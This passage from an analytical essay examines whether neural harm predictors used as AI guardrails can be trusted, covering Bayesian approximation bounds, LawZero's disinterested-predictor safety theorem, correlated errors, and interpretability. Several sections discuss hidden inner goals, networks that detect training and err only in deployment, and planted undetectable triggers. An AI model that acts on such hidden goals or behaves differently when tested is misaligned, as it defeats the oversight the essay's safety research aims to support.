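Another approach is to maintain an explicit approximation of the posterior and update it as data arrive. Ohn (2026), in *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors*, compares such a learner with an exact Bayesian. Let ε_t be the typical distance between the exact posterior and the true parameter after t observations, and α_t the typical distance between the approximate and exact posteriors. The approximation adds at most

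constant × Σ ( ε_t α_t + α_t² )

to the expected regret. If both distances shrink like 1/√t, the sum is about 29 after a million observations. If the cost were proportional to α_t alone, the sum would be about 2,000. The approximation therefore costs little if it improves as the exact posterior narrows, but a fixed error would add a cost at every step.

The theorem assumes that one fixed parameter describes the data and that small changes in the posterior have a limited effect on predictions. Ohn verifies conditions of this kind for regularised linear models, a family of sequence models and Gaussian process regression, but not for neural networks.

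The Laplace approximation, a common method for neural networks, treats the posterior over the weights as a bell curve centred on the trained values. The curve is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights would greatly increase the loss. For a big network, a full description of the curve is too large to store, so *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) keeps only the few directions that affect the loss most.

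They tested this on a network of about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, aiming for intervals that contain 90% of held-out results. With standard Bayesian updating, the intervals contained only about 60%, even with 50 directions, because the data had made the posterior too narrow in the directions they kept. When they divided the weight of the evidence by the number of training examples, three directions were enough to reach 90%. This is an extreme form of the slower learning that Grünwald and van Ommen use.

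The result was less encouraging for a network of 1.6 million weights that generates descriptions of molecules. The unmodified network produced 8,692 valid molecules out of 10,000. Random changes to the weights reduced this to 4,435 with the new scaling and three directions, but left the output almost unchanged with standard scaling. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, notes that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations. *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes another way to find the important directions in larger networks.

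Edeling and Coveney choose the number of directions by checking coverage on held-out data, so the reliability of their intervals comes from that check rather than from Bayes' rule. Their method also considers only networks whose weights are close to those of one trained network. It would leave out a theory that fits the data equally well but predicts a disaster if that theory corresponds to very different weights, as it may. A harm bound based on the highest plausible estimate depends on including such theories.

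### Can anyone measure the gap?

A held-out test estimates a network's total log loss, which is the sum of the source's entropy H and η. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the same identity for language models. To separate the two terms we need H, which is unknown for real text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that a trained model's loss gives only an upper bound on H.

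Held-out loss can therefore show that η is large, but not that it is small. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2-Base has a loss of 0.638 bits per byte and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has 0.682 under the same settings. DeepSeek's gap from the lowest possible loss must be at least 0.044 bits per byte, while Kimi's could be anything from zero up. The paper's working estimate of the lowest possible loss is 0.593, extrapolated from many models. If that is right, Kimi's gap is about 0.044 bits per byte, or 44 bits over a 1,000-byte text.

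On artificial data, researchers can calculate the exact mixture and measure how far a network falls short of it. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on several such sources. In one, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of values from two independent processes, and the code changes with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, eight-layer transformers were about 0.002 bits per symbol worse than the exact mixture. Two-layer transformers were about 0.1 bits worse and did no better than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the hidden pairs. *Universal priors* (2026) also finds that a trained transformer comes very close to the exact Bayesian answer on a problem where that answer is easy to compute.

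Even these gaps are too large for the bound to cover rare environments. The squared error of one prediction is never more than 2, so with a gap of g bits per symbol, the term η/w is informative only if the prior weight w is above g/2. For Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer transformers, w must be above 0.1%, and for Kimi it must be above about 2% if the extrapolation is right. Both thresholds are far above the reservoir attack's weight of one in a million.

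A network close to the mixture also makes the mixture's mistakes. When Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols of another source in a way that never occurred in training, the exact mixture's loss was 2.30 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the source, and the transformer's was 2.31 bits higher. Departing from the mixture can be useful. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) describes how transformers trained on enough different tasks begin to predict as if new tasks were possible, although predicting as if only the training tasks existed would give a lower loss on the training distribution.

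Feder and Urbanke's largest model has 26 million parameters. They caution that matching the mixture's loss doesn't prove that a network computes a posterior. Chatbots are a harder case, because post-training rewards them for something other than low log loss on text.

More training can't remove all of the gap. Suwandi shows that a network that discards part of its history has a minimum η equal to the information the discarded part would have added to its predictions. If an early warning would have added one bit but no longer fits in the network's context window, η is at least one bit. For Solomonoff induction, no single computable predictor can keep η below a fixed limit for sequences of every length. For any such predictor, some program generates a sequence that keeps contradicting its predictions, which adds at least 0.68 bits per symbol, multiplied by the sequence's weight in the mixture,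 to η.

Even a tester who knew η precisely wouldn't know where the network's errors are. In the reservoir example, the tester would need about 3 million sequences for a 95% chance of seeing the start of the attack. Failing every time the attack began might add only 0.001 bits to the network's average loss. If the tester knows how the attack begins, it is much easier to write out those first signs and check the network's predictions directly. This is an ordinary test on harmful cases, with no need to estimate η.

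## Whether errors could line up to permit harm

Many serious harms take several steps, and a guardrail that catches any one of them prevents the harm. Suppose an attack on a reservoir's control system takes ten actions, and two harm predictors each miss 1% of such actions. The first predictor's errors occur independently, so it misses all ten actions with a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The second misses every action in 1% of attacks and none in the rest, so 1 attack in 100 succeeds.

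The two predictors can have the same average loss. For example, if each assigns harm a probability of 1% when it misses a harmful action and 100% when it catches one, both have an average log loss of 0.066 bits per harmful action. Running complete attacks can distinguish the two predictors, but scoring actions separately can't.

Scattered errors are not always safer. If one missed action were enough to poison the reservoir, the first predictor would permit 9.6% of attacks, while the second would still permit only 1%.

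Errors can line up when many predictions rely on the same false belief. They could also line up because the network has acquired a goal of its own and underestimates harm wherever that serves the goal.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper from Yoshua Bengio's team at the nonprofit LawZero, argues that a suitable training process is very unlikely to produce errors that line up in this way. The predictor starts as a randomly initialised network and learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of any statement in ordinary language given a fixed set of data. The paper specifies what the training objective and data processing must achieve, but not how to implement them.

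Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter the data as facts, while almost everything else enters as a record that somebody said something. A web page that calls the Earth flat, for example, is recorded only as its author's claim. When the network explains such a record, it must also estimate the probability that the claim is true, so it learns to answer questions about the world as well as about what people would say. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this also removes the incentive to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving behaviour in human writing.

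Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. The same article gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose. A network could learn a similar trick if its developers selected it for accurately forecasting events it can influence. LawZero's predictor instead learns only from existing data. It can still answer questions about its own influence, in the form "what would happen if you gave the answer q?" Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, acknowledge that making these answers accurate is an open problem.

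The formal version of this requirement, called consequence invariance, uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle σ swaps possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle and every question y in context x,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The LawZero team illustrates this with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. The probability that the predictor publishes for a move to the right becomes the actual probability, within limits, so the predictor can steer the marker. Swapping left and right is a shuffle. If an invariant predictor pushes the marker to the right at position −3, it must push it equally hard to the left at position 3. It therefore can't steer the marker to position 5 from both sides. The predictor can still steer the marker to 0, because the swap leaves 0 where it is.

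The exact posterior is consequence-invariant, but a partly trained network usually isn't, because its errors break the symmetry. The team therefore applies the requirement to the training process, which must not favour one predictor over its shuffled counterpart.

In use, the same network acts as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it compares the log-odds of a harmful event H with and without the release:

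logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

If the difference reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. This rule measures relative risk, so a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 counts the same as a rise from 1% to 9.2%, since both add about 2.3 to the log-odds. The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe default, which is not true for a car heading towards an obstacle.

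### The accuracy argument

The first of the paper's two arguments is that the predictor will rarely be confident when the posterior isn't. Let P be the posterior probability and ρ a small tolerance. The predictor fails on a question if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ.

With a ρ of 2%, for example, the predictor fails on a question if its probability of harm is below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. Training produces epistemic caution if, for every ρ, the share of questions in use on which the predictor fails approaches zero as training continues.

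In every failure, Q and P differ by more than ρ/2. The LawZero team assumes that there is an error threshold δₜ that shrinks to zero as the number of training steps t grows, and that the share of questions in use with an error above δₜ also shrinks to zero. Once δₜ is below ρ/2, every failure has an error above δₜ, so the share of failures shrinks to zero.

The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that the network converges to the posterior on the questions it receives in use, the assumption an operator would most like to have proved. It gives no rate of convergence, and when harm is rare, even a small share of failures can include every harmful action. An agent that searches for the predictor's mistakes also changes which questions the predictor receives.

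In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes the resulting honesty as one-sided. With enough data and computation, the predictor's confident answers would be trustworthy, but it might still omit something it has learned. Because future harm is rarely certain either way, Bengio would ask about the posterior probability of harm. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false, even if the harm is a matter of chance. But deciding whether it is true could take far more computation than anyone has.

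### The safety theorem

The second argument concerns predictors that have not yet converged. The LawZero team calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H, compared with always withholding answers, by more than A_safe, a limit the designers choose. The probabilities come from the posterior. The rise is measured over the whole period of use, whereas α applies to one answer at a time.

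The theorem sorts predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss and uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C_bad limits how much training can increase that share. In every band and at every step of training, the share of dangerous predictors must be at most C_bad times its value in the same band before training.

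Training must also never reach a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start. Write D for the set of dangerous predictors, B for a band, Prₜ for probabilities after t steps and Pr₀ for probabilities before training. Then

Prₜ(D) = Σ Prₜ(D | B) · Prₜ(B), summing over bands B,

≤ Σ C_bad · Pr₀(D | B) · Prₜ(B)

≤ C_bad · R_shell · Σ Prₜ(B) = C_bad · R_shell.

The first inequality is the condition on C_bad, and the second holds because no band starts with a share above R_shell. The last sum is 1 because every predictor is in exactly one band.

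If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. This chance comes from the random elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A developer who trains one predictor and deploys it for years takes this chance once, and the guarantee provides no further assurance if that predictor turns out to be dangerous.

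The paper calls the theorem "algebraic" once the condition on C_bad is granted, and says that neither factor in the bound is directly computable. A large enough C_bad often satisfies the condition trivially. If dangerous predictors initially make up at least a share r of every band, setting C_bad to 1/r always satisfies it, but the bound is then at least 100%. The theorem is informative only if there are separate reasons to think that the product of the two factors is small.

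In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says the guarantee protects against anything that a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. But the incompetence of typical random networks doesn't make R_shell small, because R_shell is the largest share in *any* band, including the bands that contain highly accurate predictors. Random weights almost never produce such a predictor, but one that they did produce would be just as capable as a trained one. The paper recognises this and argues separately that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss.

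A further assumption is that the posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail. This could fail if many small risks add up. For example, if 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects add, the total rise is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If the posterior were dangerous, most predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell would be near 1.

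The argument does not cover isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. Since the probabilities of harm come from the posterior, the argument also doesn't cover hazards that the data fail to reveal. These exclusions leave out much of the risk for an operator, because an attack that poisons a reservoir does the same harm whatever caused the guardrail to miss it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

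### How rare are coordinated errors?

The LawZero team argues that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In its example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm is severe damage to many users who were healthy at the start. Causing it might take 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, so the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any particular one of these errors, and the errors are independent, then the share that make all of them is

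0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

The team calls the 1% figure illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the tiny result relies on that assumption. If we know only that 1% of predictors make each error, the share that make all 10,000 could be anything from zero to 1%.

Suppose 1 predictor in 1,000 has learned that a warm tone makes a reply safe, and bases all its judgements on this one false feature. If the chatbot's harmful replies are warm, at least 1 predictor in 1,000 makes all 10,000 errors, so R_shell is at least 0.1%. C_bad can't be below 1, because the condition must already hold before training changes anything. The theorem's bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor therefore can't be below 1 in 1,000.

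Errors can be correlated even in a single artificial neuron with random weights. Suppose the neuron has ten yes-or-no inputs, adds up the weights of those that are present, and labels an action harmful if the total is positive. Each weight is drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The neuron then has a 50% chance of labeling any given combination of inputs safe, as long as at least one input is present. There are 1,023 such combinations, and if their labels were independent, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 10⁻³⁰⁸. But the neuron labels them all safe whenever all ten weights are negative, which happens 1 time in 1,024.

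The paper's appendix has a more careful argument that replaces independence with geometry. In its simplest version, predictors with equal loss are points on a sphere in d dimensions, where d is roughly the number of possible questions. A predictor is dangerous only if more than a share v of its total squared error lies in m dimensions that matter for the harm. For a point chosen at random, the average share is m/d, which we can call a. If v is greater than a, the chance of reaching v is at most

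exp( −(d/2) · [ v ln(v/a) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − a)) ] ).

With 1,000,000 dimensions (d), of which 10,000 matter (m), and a v of 2%, the bound is about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. With the same proportions but only 100 dimensions, one of which matters, the bound is 82%. The result therefore depends on how many of the network's errors can vary separately.

That number could be much smaller than the number of questions. A network with a billion weights can change its answers in at most a billion independent directions, and answers that use the same internal feature tend to change together. The team acknowledges that the rarity can disappear if the harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss hardly changes, because those directions contain many predictors. The full bound also has terms for the number of harmful patterns, for uneven initialization and for anything visible during training that happens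 to point towards dangerous predictors. Nobody has estimated these terms for a real network.

### Which predictors training favours

Experiments on small networks give some evidence about both factors. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared how often stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, arrives at a given function with how often random weights that fit the training data produce it. The two probabilities were closely correlated across several architectures and data sets, and random weights that fit the data were much more likely to produce simple functions with low error.

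The close match is favorable for C_bad because it suggests that, among functions that fit the data, training mostly picks each one in proportion to how often random weights would produce it. But the preference for simple functions makes lined-up errors much more likely than a count of possible error patterns would suggest, which is unfavorable for R_shell. Specifying 10,000 separate errors, each with a 1% chance, takes about 66,000 bits, whereas the rule "a warm reply is safe" causes all of them and takes only a few hundred bits to write down.

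The same bias also helps remove false rules that the data contradict. If the training data include many warm but manipulative replies, the false rule increases the loss, and another simple rule will probably replace it. The danger is greatest when the false rule and the true one agree on nearly all the training data, as in the underspecified models that D'Amour and colleagues studied. Training many copies and comparing them may not reveal the problem, because the copies can all be biased toward the false rule.

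Later work shows that training can add biases of its own. Peleg and Hein (2024) compared trained networks with random ones that fitted the same small data sets. They found that wider networks generalised better because of a bias in gradient descent, while the effects of depth came from the architecture. It is therefore not safe to assume by default that C_bad is close to 1. None of these experiments measured dangerous predictors, which would be much harder to recognise than wrong labels on a small data set.

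### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

A network might also learn to run its own search, with a goal that differs from the training objective. This search, which researchers call an inner optimizer, could answer most questions well and underestimate harm only when that served its goal. The LawZero team replies that the theorem doesn't depend on where errors come from. An inner optimizer is dangerous only if it keeps up a pattern of errors that permits harm, and the team expects such patterns to be rare at every level of loss. Training also never rewards the network for achieving that inner goal.

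The second point is a good reason to prefer this kind of training to reinforcement learning on real-world results, which does reward a network for changing the world. The first point is weaker, because an inner optimizer is one mechanism that can coordinate thousands of errors. Such an optimizer resembles the false rule about warm replies, but it can also adapt to new situations.

According to the paper, such an optimizer's errors would raise the training loss, but errors on rare questions barely change the average loss. The paper requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, but questions about the chatbot's critical replies could still be a tiny share of them.

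ELK, in the title of Bengio's talk, stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its answers may not reflect that knowledge. The team's partial solution is to make the predictor reason through statements in ordinary language. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Auditors can read these statements, and training penalises probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. This should make a false rationale hard to maintain, and a hidden schemer that the model can describe in words should appear among the explanations.

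The team concedes that the network may also hold beliefs it can't express in words, so the problem is only partly solved. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hardest, he named the risk that the statements would drift from their ordinary meaning. He expects they won't, but he couldn't rule it out and suggested testing for it. If "harm" gradually came to mean "harm that somebody reports", the guardrail could miss every unreported harm while its explanations still looked consistent.

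### Criticism and experiments

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about an earlier version of the proposal, raises two main objections. One is that a predictor with no goals can still give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do the work. The LawZero guardrail is meant to catch such answers, but it can do so only if it detects the danger.

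The other objection is that passive observation can't reveal what causes what unless the learner also makes assumptions about causes or acts on the world. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. These assumptions seem enough for many everyday harms but may not be for unfamiliar ones. For example, if engineers run a certain command only during outages, the records will link it to lost data whether it causes or prevents the loss. If the posterior is wrong about this, the theorem offers no protection, because it measures danger by the posterior.

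The post doesn't discuss C_bad or R_shell, which came later. Experiments on the predictor itself were still plans when Bengio spoke to 80,000 Hours. One plan is to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. Another is to fine-tune an existing model, which is much cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantee because the starting point is no longer random. Bengio thinks the result would probably still be safe.

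Both plans would measure honesty and capability, but not C_bad or R_shell directly. Capability may also be hard to compare. Bengio reports that most open-weight models lose benchmark performance after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers overfitted them to the benchmarks.

In an experiment described on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity while it read one of several sentences, either by switching parts of the activity off or by adding random noise. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training to make it more robust, so the researchers discuss whether a model could detect such disturbances and infer that it is in training. A harm predictor that could do this might make errors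 only in use, where they would not add to its training loss.

The LawZero team proposes testing its claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, though finding none would not prove the claim. By the 3/n rule, researchers would need about 300 separate training runs with no dangerous predictors to show with 95% confidence that training produces one at most 1% of the time, and their search would have to catch every dangerous one.

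Such a search is hardest if somebody has tampered with the training, a case the theorem excludes. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, it is possible to plant some flaws that no efficient black-box test can detect.

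## Whether a guarantee can replace understanding the model

The case for using an opaque harm predictor under a guarantee has four steps:

1. An operator may rely on a prediction if its source is reliable in the relevant conditions.
2. A theorem whose assumptions are true shows that the source is reliable.
3. The operator can check those assumptions without opening the model.
4. So the operator doesn't need to understand the model.

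Planted flaws that no efficient black-box test can detect are an obvious problem for the third step. Philosophers also dispute the first two.

### Relying on a reliable source

The first premise comes from reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. For example, most people can't explain how they recognise a friend's face, but they are justified in believing that the person they see is their friend.

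In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to check. Under their "computational reliabilism", researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require reasons to think it is. These can come from verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a record of successes and failures, or expert knowledge. Each source of evidence must itself be reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain ends. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) uses the same theory to argue that doctors can have good reasons to trust opaque medical AI.

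Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors can also be wrong about what they think they understand. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a plausible theory of how breast cancer recurs, until trials showed the theory was false. Insisting on a model that people understand could lead to avoidable deaths if an opaque model is more accurate.

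But a trial of aspirin is informative about future patients partly because human bodies change slowly and nobody is trying to make aspirin fail. With a harm predictor, new kinds of action may appear every month, and attackers may search for its mistakes.

Another medical case shows that a prediction can be accurate because of a precaution that people might drop if they relied on the prediction. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A held-out test on hospital records would confirm the prediction, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would endanger those patients. A harm predictor could make the same mistake if engineers always double-check commands that delete databases. Such commands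 would rarely do harm, so the predictor would rate them as safe, and the company might then drop the double check.

Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight on asthma. A defender of opaque models can reply that the hospital should use the network only to predict deaths under existing care. That would work, but somebody has to notice the problem first, which is much easier when the weight is visible.

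### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that reliability can't depend only on how often a system is right. Suppose a face-recognition program has always identified the right suspect and then identifies an innocent person as the suspect. Its error rate has hardly changed, but Humphreys thinks one error this serious is reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

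*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Its navigation software reused modules that had worked properly on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's different trajectory, the horizontal velocity value was too large for the space the program had reserved for it.

Durán replies that a random error can be bad luck, which doesn't make a program unreliable. Users can check whether an error was random by running the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic, and they should check whether the evidence for the program's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. This test is of little use for a harm predictor, because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer to the same input, so almost all its errors recur. A rerun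 after a disaster is also too late to prevent it. It is better to accept Humphreys's point and bound the expected loss instead of the error rate, as conformal risk control does, although this requires a great many harmful cases when the worst possible loss is large.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, similarly argue that the required reliability should rise with the stakes. They also think reliability depends on the user. If a rescue robot's display shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Most users can't assess a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need a list of the system's main components, the crucial design choices and the problems its developers foresee. This is far less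 than a full understanding of the model but more than a black-box test provides.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that people generally have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. For example, US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool that needs more than 130 inputs, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. It also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of inputs, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs contain at least one error.

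Understanding a model can also improve it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team correct its data and made a significant difference to performance.

Rudin also objects to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. If the explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The paper notes that this would probably rule out black boxes in nearly all such decisions.

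Rudin's evidence is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or the size of a payment. A team building a guardrail for payments should therefore try a short list of rules before a neural network. Such rules are much less likely to work for commands written in code or messages in ordinary language, where the relevant features are hard to name in advance.

### Learning without a free lunch

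A well-known objection to the second premise comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the results of previous days. Three days of tasty or not-tasty breakfasts have eight possible histories. Any prediction method makes no mistakes in one of these histories, one mistake in each of three others, two mistakes in each of another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight, every method is wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the past suggests.

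This seems to imply that no learning method is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that giving all histories equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Equal weighting treats each breakfast as a fair coin toss, so the past contains no information about the future. The valid, weaker conclusion is that no method that uses only data can succeed in every possible world.

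Standard learning methods also take a hypothesis class as input, and their guarantees are relative to that class. Suppose that for every model in the class, the training error is within ε of the true error. Let h be the model with the lowest training error and h* the one with the lowest true error. Then

err(h) ≤ train(h) + ε ≤ train(h*) + ε ≤ err(h*) + 2ε.

Choosing the model with the highest training error has no such guarantee, so the theory does give a reason to prefer some methods over others. But like any agnostic guarantee, this one is useful only if the class contains a good model, and choosing such a class takes knowledge that the theorem doesn't provide.

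A held-out test needs no hypothesis class. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because the test doesn't guarantee that the predictor will pass. If the labels were coin tosses, the predictor would have about a 10⁻⁹⁰ chance of getting all 299 new cases right.

Even when its assumptions are true, a theorem doesn't show that a particular predictor is reliable. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, point out that these guarantees hold only before anyone draws the sample. Suppose developers submit 1,000 predictors to a regulator. Ten never miss a harmful action, and the other 990 miss just over 1% of them. The regulator tests each predictor on 299 new harmful cases and approves those with no misses. It approves all ten good predictors and about 49 of the others. As promised, the test passes a bad predictor less than 5% of the time, but about 83% of the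 approved predictors are bad. To judge any one of them, the regulator also has to know something about how often developers produce good predictors.

### Why prefer simple models?

In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni treat the problem of induction as a question about which methods are reliable, and they use learning theory to address it. In this theory, a class of models is simple if its VC dimension is low, which can be different from having few parameters. For example, rules of the form "a dose x is harmful if sin(bx) is positive" have only one parameter, b, but their VC dimension is infinite. For any number of suitably chosen doses, every possible set of labels has a value of b that fits it.

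*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) justifies a preference for simple models without the common assumption that the truth is probably simple. If developers want training error to be a good guide to true error, they have to limit the complexity of the class they search, because a sufficiently complex class can fit any data. They can still consider more complex classes if they add a penalty for complexity to the training error and choose the model with the lowest total. If no simple model works well, the training error will probably be high, so the developers can see that they need a better class.

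For a harm predictor, this warning works only if the mistakes are common enough to affect the training error. The simple but false rule "a warm reply is safe", for example, might hardly raise that error. Sterkenburg's argument gives developers a good reason to penalise complexity, but not to trust a simple rule on cases that are rare or absent in the data.

### Checking assumptions from outside

The third premise is that an operator can check the assumptions without examining the model's internals. Operators can test some assumptions against data, and developers can enforce others by design, but several important ones can be supported only by argument.

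| Assumption | Where it matters | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor rarely errs on cases like those tested | Any use of a test result | Data: labelled cases |
| The observable features of cases have not changed | Methods that detect distribution shift | Data: unlabelled cases from use |
| The test cases are a random sample from a known source | Held-out tests, conformal prediction | Design: random selection |
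| Developers did not tune the model on the test cases | Held-out tests | Design: an outside tester keeps the cases secret |
| Analysts chose the prior or file format before seeing the data | Complexity bounds | Design: a dated record |
| An attacker gets only a few attempts | Limits on searching for a missed case | Design: a person takes over after several blocked actions |
| Future harms will resemble recorded ones | Nearly all guarantees for future use | Argument |
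| The records include all serious harms | Any bound on real harm | Argument, with partial checks |
| The hypothesis class contains the truth | Many online guarantees, Bayesian harm bounds | Argument |
| The mentor never causes a catastrophe | Safety from asking for help | Argument, with a limited record |
| The predictor behaves the same way in tests and in use | Held-out tests | Argument, with partial evidence from inside the model |

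Understanding the model's internals would do little to support most of the assumptions that need an argument. An operator who understood every neuron would still need to study thieves to judge whether they will change their methods next year, and sensors to judge whether a log includes every chemical spill. Understanding the network also wouldn't resolve the usual objection to realizability, that no class anyone could write down contains an exact theory of the world.

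Of the assumptions that need an argument, only the last in the table is about the predictor itself. A network might have a planted trigger, or it might detect tests and behave well only during them. More test cases of the same kind would reveal neither problem, so the third premise fails in both cases.

### Partial evidence from inside the model

Researchers can find a specific fault in a network without a full account of how it works. Grote and colleagues describe a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Once researchers know this, they can test the model on images of huskies in snow and measure how often it is wrong.

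Developers could do the same for a harm predictor. If its internal activity suggests that a warm tone makes it rate a reply as safe, they could write 299 independent harmful replies in a warm tone and count the misses to bound the miss rate for replies of that kind. Calibration and conformal prediction can protect a dangerous group of cases only after somebody has identified it, and inspecting the predictor would help with that.

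It is harder to show that a network has no hidden fault. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a predictor has a planted trigger. An interpretability tool finds 80% of such triggers and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a trigger falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

A 2.2% chance is still too high for a predictor that protects a reservoir, but ordinary held-out cases might not have reduced it at all.

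The developer also needs evidence that the tool finds 80% of triggers. If researchers plant triggers in 14 networks and the tool finds them all, they can be 95% confident that it finds at least 80%. This conclusion holds only if the real trigger comes from the same distribution as the planted ones, and an attacker who knows about the tool will try to plant a different kind. Grote and colleagues warn that existing explanation methods can disagree with one another and that attackers can fool them. Interpretability therefore needs its own evidence of reliability, but it can provide useful evidence without a full account of the network, which Anthropic's team no longer expects soon.

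### Neural networks in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has had to decide what evidence would justify using neural networks in aircraft. In 2020 it published a joint report with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that works on autonomous flight. Among other challenges, they examined EASA's need for performance guarantees. They developed a "W-shaped" process called learning assurance, which extends the usual process for developing aircraft software with steps for managing data, training a network and verifying the trained model.

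EASA's later concept paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person as a team. It asks applicants to provide quantified generalization bounds and check them on test data. A bound based on the complexity of a large network is often vacuous or looser than one from a held-out test, as it was for guard models, so the test data will probably have to provide most of the evidence.

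EASA says the concept papers leave several areas where more research is needed to find efficient and practicable ways for applicants to comply, and it set up a project called MLEAP to recommend some. It also studied formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check properties of a system, with Collins Aerospace.

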